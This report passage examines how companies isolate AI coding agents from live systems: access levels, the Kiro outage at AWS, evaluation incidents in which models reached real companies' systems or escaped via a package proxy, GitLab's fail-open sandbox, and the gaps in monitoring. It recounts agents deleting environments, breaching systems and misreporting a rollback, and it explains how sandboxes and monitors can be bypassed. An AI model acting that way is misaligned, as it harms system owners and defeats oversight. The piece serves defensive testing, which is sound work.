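Rollback also removes good work. According to Replit's terms, quoted by The Stack, it reverses the user's own edits as well as the agent's. On a live database, the loss can be worse. If the shop discovers at three o'clock that an agent damaged its orders at two, restoring the two o'clock snapshot erases an hour of sales. Staff would have to recover those from payment records, as PocketOS's customers did with their bookings.

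Someone must also notice the damage while a good snapshot still exists. A deleted database is obvious, but if an agent miscalculates discounts, the error might go unnoticed for ten days. If snapshots are kept for only seven days, all the remaining ones would then contain the error.

### When the agent needs the live system

A devbox with made-up data suits the discount repair, but some engineering work requires access to production. During an outage, the fault may appear only under real traffic. Incorrect customer records have to be corrected in the live database, and replacing a failing server means changing the actual infrastructure. If companies exclude agents from all of this work, people must either do it more slowly themselves or copy an agent's commands into a terminal.

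Anthropic says that a year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. It argues that refusing access means giving up more as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team.

This is a serious objection to isolating agents completely from live systems. It is weaker evidence about customer-facing systems, because Anthropic is describing internal services and doesn't report how often agents have damaged them. Anthropic also considers it necessary to limit the damage agents can do, and in April 2026 it judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released.

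A company can give an agent several levels of authority between full isolation and full access. Suppose the discount bug has already overcharged 3,000 of the shop's customers. The table lists the levels, starting with the least authority.

| Access | How the agent could help | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exported logs | Find when the overcharging began | Logs may contain customer data or a prompt injection |
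| Read-only replica | Work out what each customer should have paid | The agent could disclose every record it can read |
| Proposed change | Write a correction for another system to apply | A reviewer could approve a wrong correction |
| Temporary narrow access | Correct the orders itself | It could damage any order within its permission before the access ends |
| Delayed deletion | Delete duplicate orders directly | People may notice a mistake too late to recover the data |

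A program outside the devbox can remove passwords and card numbers from the shop's logs and copy the rest in, so the agent can read them without a connection to the live servers. But logs often include text from strangers, such as customers' search queries, so an attacker can place instructions for the agent in the logs.

An agent without access to production can also give bad advice to someone who has access. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links problems on Amazon's retail website to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that AI wasn't the cause, and that its systems had let a user's error have too broad an effect. However, according to Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone removed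 the reference before a meeting about them.

A read-only replica is a continuously updated copy of the live database that its readers can't change. Replit's agent can read production data through one. New changes may take a moment to appear, so an agent might miss an order a customer has just placed. Privacy is the bigger problem, so the shop could give the agent a view that contains order numbers and prices but no names or addresses.

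Replit's publishing process, for example, uses a separate system to apply proposed changes. Before approving a change, the user can create a preview, a temporary copy of the production environment with the change applied, and try the app there.

The preview can reveal faults that don't appear with invented data. For example, Replit warns that adding a uniqueness constraint may fail in production if existing rows contain duplicates. The result still depends on what the user notices and approves. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit treats the old column as deleted and drops its data.

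The shop could add a fixed check to its correction. The agent writes a script that should change exactly 3,000 orders, and a separate system runs it as a transaction, so the database keeps either all of the changes or none. If the script would change 300,000 orders, the system cancels the transaction. This catches a correction that is too broad, but not one that sets the wrong price on the right orders.

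Direct access makes more sense in an outage, when the agent may need to try a repair, look at the result and try another. A service outside the sandbox could give the agent a database account that can change only the price column in the affected orders and expires after 30 minutes. The agent could still set all 3,000 prices to zero before the account expires.

Delayed deletion lets the agent act directly but keeps the deleted data for a while. Railway now keeps it for 48 hours. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, during which the user can ask Replit support to restore it. Neither delay prevents an outage or covers deletions inside the database, though Replit has a separate recovery process for deleted rows and tables.

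### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Narrow access works only if it is as narrow as the company intended. A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, involved access that was too broad. Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about how much Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, contributed to the outage.

According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's February 2026 report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the agent's work didn't go through the approval that a person's would usually need. A senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

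In its reply, Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, in one of AWS's 39 regions. A Reuters report carried by The Standard places that region in mainland China. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

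The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that three employees linked it to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

The explanations for the December outage are compatible. Amazon says the engineer's role had more permissions than intended, which would have made the deletion possible. The newspaper's sources say Kiro chose to delete the environment, which would have triggered the outage. An engineer with the same permissions might have made the same mistake or chosen a less drastic repair. Nobody outside Amazon can judge how unreasonable Kiro's choice was without knowing what task it had.

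Amazon's explanation nevertheless supports structural limits, because a correctly configured role would have blocked the deletion no matter who chose it. The company has since required peer review for production access. A second person may now notice an excessive permission, but the cloud service will still enforce whatever permissions the reviewers approve.

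## Checking that the isolation holds

In the Kiro outage, the engineer's role had more permissions than Amazon intended. A mistake like that can stay hidden until somebody uses the extra permissions. The programmer who set up the online shop's devboxes believes they can't reach production, but a colleague may since have connected two networks or copied a key into the machine image. Either change could go unnoticed because the agents would keep fixing bugs as before.

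"Isolated" is too vague to test, but the shop can test narrower claims, such as that nothing on a devbox can change the live database. In 2026, three AI companies disclosed what had happened in environments whose isolation nobody had tested properly.

### Isolation that nobody had checked

AI companies measure how well new models can attack computer systems, normally in closed environments with invented targets. All three disclosures concerned tests that involved Irregular, a company that runs such evaluations:

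- According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.
- Meta said in a statement carried by CTV News that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service.
- Google confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed the protected systems of three companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

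In each case, the model had internet access by mistake, although Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had none. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. The earliest incidents date from April, and neither company noticed the open connection for months. On 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began to review 141,006 evaluation runs, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything either.

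Only six of those runs led to the incidents, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a few hundred transcripts would probably have found nothing wrong. Anthropic says it would have helped to test every path to the internet before the evaluations and to watch the logs during them.

Devboxes need testing too, because a company that rents or builds one is relying on somebody's statement that the connection is closed, and that statement may be wrong or out of date.

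The models' behaviour is harder to generalise to ordinary coding. IBM notes that the researchers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their normal safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards in its released models would have blocked what happened, though that is its own judgement. The incidents therefore don't show how often an agent repairing a discount code would break into a stranger's server. But an agent on a poorly isolated devbox may not need to break into anything, as at PocketOS, where the agent only had to find a token.

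### Five properties to test

The table lists five properties that make up the shop's idea of isolation. The checks use decoys, so a failed check does no harm. For example, the shop can add an invented customer to its live database and keep her out of all its test data.

| Property | What it rests on | Check from inside a devbox | Change that would silently break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change production | No route to the live servers, and no credential they accept | Try to edit the decoy customer's record with every credential on the devbox | Somebody joins the two networks and leaves a live password in a settings file |
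| The agent can't read production data | Invented test data, and tools without access to live records | Search the test database, the logs and every tool for the decoy customer | Somebody refreshes the test database from a live backup |
| The agent can't send data to unapproved places | A firewall, and a proxy with an allowlist | Contact a server that the shop owns but hasn't approved, both through the proxy and directly | Somebody removes the firewall rule that blocks direct connections |
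| The agent can't affect other tasks | Separate machines, and shared caches that agents can't write to | Try to connect to a second devbox, and to write a marker in the shared cache | Somebody opens SSH between devboxes or makes the cache writable |
| Nothing remains after disposal | A new disk from a clean image, and revoked tokens | Leave a marker file, dispose of the devbox, then look for the file and try the old token on the next one | Somebody starts reusing machines to save time |

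None of the changes in the last column would make an agent's ordinary work fail, and several would make it easier.

On a laptop, the shop would also need to test the sandbox's file rules. It can try to create an empty file outside the workspace and to write through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Anthropic warns that a link inside an approved folder can point outside it, and that a sandbox has to work out where the link leads before deciding whether to allow access.

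Each group of checks needs at least one request that should succeed. Otherwise, if the proxy has crashed and every request fails, the checks could wrongly indicate that the allowlist works. The checks also have to run with the same machine image, account and start-up procedure as the agent, because running the same commands from an administrator's account doesn't show what the agent can access.

Checks like these find only the openings their author thought of. The environment that OpenAI's models escaped in July would probably have passed the check for unapproved destinations, since it had no direct internet access, but the models got out through its package proxy.

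### When GitLab's sandbox is missing

In December 2026, GitLab published a guide to testing the sandbox around its own agents. The guide is a good example because the sandbox can be missing without anything appearing to go wrong.

GitLab calls an agent's run in its CI system a flow. The sandbox around a flow is Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime, or SRT, which checks network requests against a list of approved domains. It lets the flow write only to its working folder and `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files. SRT protects a flow only if three conditions hold:

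1. The container image that the flow starts from includes SRT.
2. The flow runs on a CI runner.
3. The job can create user and mount namespaces, which give its processes their own view of user accounts and files.

If SRT is missing or can't create the sandbox, GitLab by default runs the flow anyway. This is called failing open, whereas failing closed would stop the flow. The unsandboxed flow can connect to anything the runner can reach, and the group's network rules no longer apply. GitLab calls this a "graceful fallback" because agents keep working when a runner is misconfigured.

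A routine change can cause this. If a developer at the shop switches the project to a different container image to get a particular version of Python, and that image doesn't include SRT, every later flow in that project runs without the sandbox. The third condition can fail because of a setting on the runner's host. Extra privileges can help the job create namespaces, but not if the host's limit on user namespaces is zero.

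GitLab says a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected". The job's log contains a warning that the command is running directly, but people have little reason to open the log when the job has succeeded.

A successful run tells the shop almost nothing about the sandbox, because the sandbox changes the result only when the agent tries something forbidden. An agent that edits three files and runs the tests gets the same result either way. Success may even count slightly against the sandbox. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, one model completed 71.9% of its tasks without restrictions and 53.9% under a strict policy. Suppose the shop is 90% sure that its sandbox is on, and its agent has the same success rates. By Bayes' rule, its confidence after a successful run should be:

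**(0.9 × 0.539) / (0.9 × 0.539 + 0.1 × 0.719) ≈ 0.87**

A forbidden request is far more informative. Suppose the request always fails when the sandbox works, but only 2% of the time without the sandbox, for example because the other server is down. One failed request then raises the shop's confidence that the sandbox works from 90% to 99.8%.

### Making the sandbox compulsory

GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which stops the job with an error if SRT is missing or can't start. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and a project can't turn it off in its own configuration file.

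The drawback of failing closed is that one wrong setting on a runner can stop all the agents that use it. But the people waiting for those agents will notice within minutes and get it fixed. With the default setting, the same mistake could go unnoticed for months, as the open connections at Irregular did.

GitLab documents a gap in the new setting. The setting checks whether the job can find a command named `srt`, but a project that uses its own image could supply an altered copy that enforces nothing. A project's setup script could also replace `srt`, because the script runs outside the sandbox and before GitLab starts `srt`. GitLab therefore says the requirement can't guarantee isolation in these projects. The second firewall that GitLab suggests would still work, because neither the image nor the script controls it.

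A system can also fail closed and still allow access when no rule exists. GitLab lets administrators set rules for each tool an agent may use. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools at all if a persistent error prevents the system from working out the rules. But the agent may always use a tool that has no rule, even if an administrator forgot to write one. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would refuse access in both cases.

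### A test that prints its own evidence

GitLab's guide comes with a flow called Sandbox Probe, which customers can copy into their own group. When someone mentions the flow in a comment, an agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output. The agent doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results. This matters because an agent's account of its own environment can be wrong, as it was when Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work.

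One script makes 14 checks and compares each result with the expected one. The other prints the commands' raw output, in a form short enough for GitLab's session page to show in full. The checks fall into three groups:

- **Configuration.** The script compares the rules that should apply with the settings in force on the runner.
- **Files.** It tries to write to permitted and protected places. GitLab's default image runs everything as root, so ordinary file permissions wouldn't stop these writes. If one fails, the sandbox must have blocked it.
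- **Network.** It contacts five domains, each in three ways.

The report's first line reads either ACTIVE or NOT ACTIVE. ACTIVE means that the sandbox's settings exist and that the sandbox blocked a write outside the permitted folders. If the line reads NOT ACTIVE, the remaining results probably describe a flow without a sandbox.

The guide reports running the probe on 16 October 2026 in both of GitLab's network modes. In flexible mode, a project can add domains to the group's allowlist. In strict mode, GitLab ignores such additions but still enforces the project's domain blocks.

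| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gitlab.com` | Allowed | Allowed | The network connection works |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed | Allowed | GitLab's recommended list is in use |
| `pypi.org` | Blocked | Blocked | A project's block overrides the recommended list |
| `example.com` | Allowed | Blocked | Strict mode ignores the project's own allowlist |
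| `httpbin.org` | Blocked | Blocked | The proxy refuses a domain that is on no list |

All 14 checks gave the expected result in both modes. They did so again in flexible mode on 17 November, with a newer version of the probe that included the ACTIVE line.

The probe doesn't test traffic to private network addresses, which doesn't go through the proxy. The shop's live database has such an address, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent is cut off from it. The probe also can't test the rule that protects SSH keys, because the default image has no SSH folder. The flow's GitLab token remains available inside the sandbox because the agent needs it.

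The result also applies only to the project where the probe ran. GitLab gave that project no custom image or setup script so that every check would run inside the sandbox. Another project with its own image could lack the sandbox even when the probe's result in this one is ACTIVE. The shop could instead run the same scripts at the start of every real job, add a check of the live database's address, and stop the job if anything succeeds that should be blocked.

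### What monitoring can see

Isolation also hides the agent from the company's security software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff laptops to watch for signs of an attack. When businesses evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs the agent in a virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single hypervisor process, and the EDR can't inspect the programs running in the guest.

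Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which the company concedes isn't the same as live monitoring. A security team that sees an upload begin might be able to stop it, but a team that reads about it the next morning can only replace the keys and warn the people whose data was uploaded.

Installing monitoring software inside the virtual machine would restore some of the detail, but an agent with root access there could switch the software off or edit its logs. The agent can't edit records that other systems collect outside the boundary.

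| Record kept outside the sandbox | What it can recover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy's log | Destinations, times and refused requests | The contents of encrypted traffic, unless the proxy decrypts it |
| Tool server's log | Each tool call and its inputs | What the agent did with the answer |
| Logs of the code host and cloud services | Each action the agent's token authorised | Who was really acting, if the agent used a person's token |
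| Harness's log, if the harness runs outside | The prompt, the proposed commands and their output | What a program did without printing anything |

Together these can show what left the sandbox and roughly why, but not every file a malicious package read before sending data.

Some of these systems can intervene as well as record. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy outside the sandbox that runs the customer's own code on each outgoing request. The code can log, change or cancel the request. This lets the customer control the sandbox's network traffic live, even though the customer can't watch the processes inside.

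Disposing of an environment makes investigation harder. GitLab removes a flow's temporary pipeline when the flow ends, and destroying a devbox erases everything on its disk, including any malicious program. The shop therefore has to export its records before disposal, and may want to keep a copy of the disk when a check fails. According to GitLab's *AI Governance*, customers can download an unalterable copy of a GitLab session, including the prompt, tools and model, or send the events to their security monitoring system as they occur.

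GitLab's records of other companies' agents are weaker evidence. Cursor and Codex run on the developer's own machine, and a background job there sends their sessions to GitLab every 30 minutes. An agent with the developer's full permissions could probably stop that job or change a session before the job sends it.

The records can also be dangerous for an agent to read. After the phishing exercise in which Claude uploaded cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A company that asks an agent to investigate its logs runs the same risk, because the logs may contain the injection that caused the incident. The investigating agent should therefore have few permissions.

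### Outside tests and companies' own reports

Most claims about how well a system isolates its agents come from the company that built it. Stripe has published no test of its devboxes. GitLab tested its own product, although customers can repeat the test. Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts with Irregular, whose evaluation environments were involved in all three incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would get access to all the transcripts.

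Companies also decide which failures to make public, and their standards differ, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to how often isolation fails. Irregular told Google about the Gemini incidents in late July, and Google confirmed them on 18 September. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google hadn't considered public disclosure necessary because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. Anthropic published its incidents a week after it began looking for them.

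Most independent research examines the products themselves. *AI Code Sandboxes* measured how much five sandbox engines expose to an attacker, and Amiet compared four tools for Kudelski Security. Outside researchers also found the defects in Claude Cowork and in Docker's credential broker. This work can help a company choose a product or learn about a flaw, but none of it measures how often devboxes lose their isolation in everyday use.

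Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products. He praises Anthropic's account of its own systems as an exception. Outsiders can use a detailed description to decide what to test, but a company can describe a boundary accurately and still configure it wrongly.

The shop's isolation depends on its own routes, keys and tools, and no study of a product covers those. The shop could hire security testers, give them a shell on an ordinary devbox and ask them to change the decoy customer's record. Unlike a fixed script, the testers could look for ways in that the shop hadn't considered, such as taking over the package mirror.
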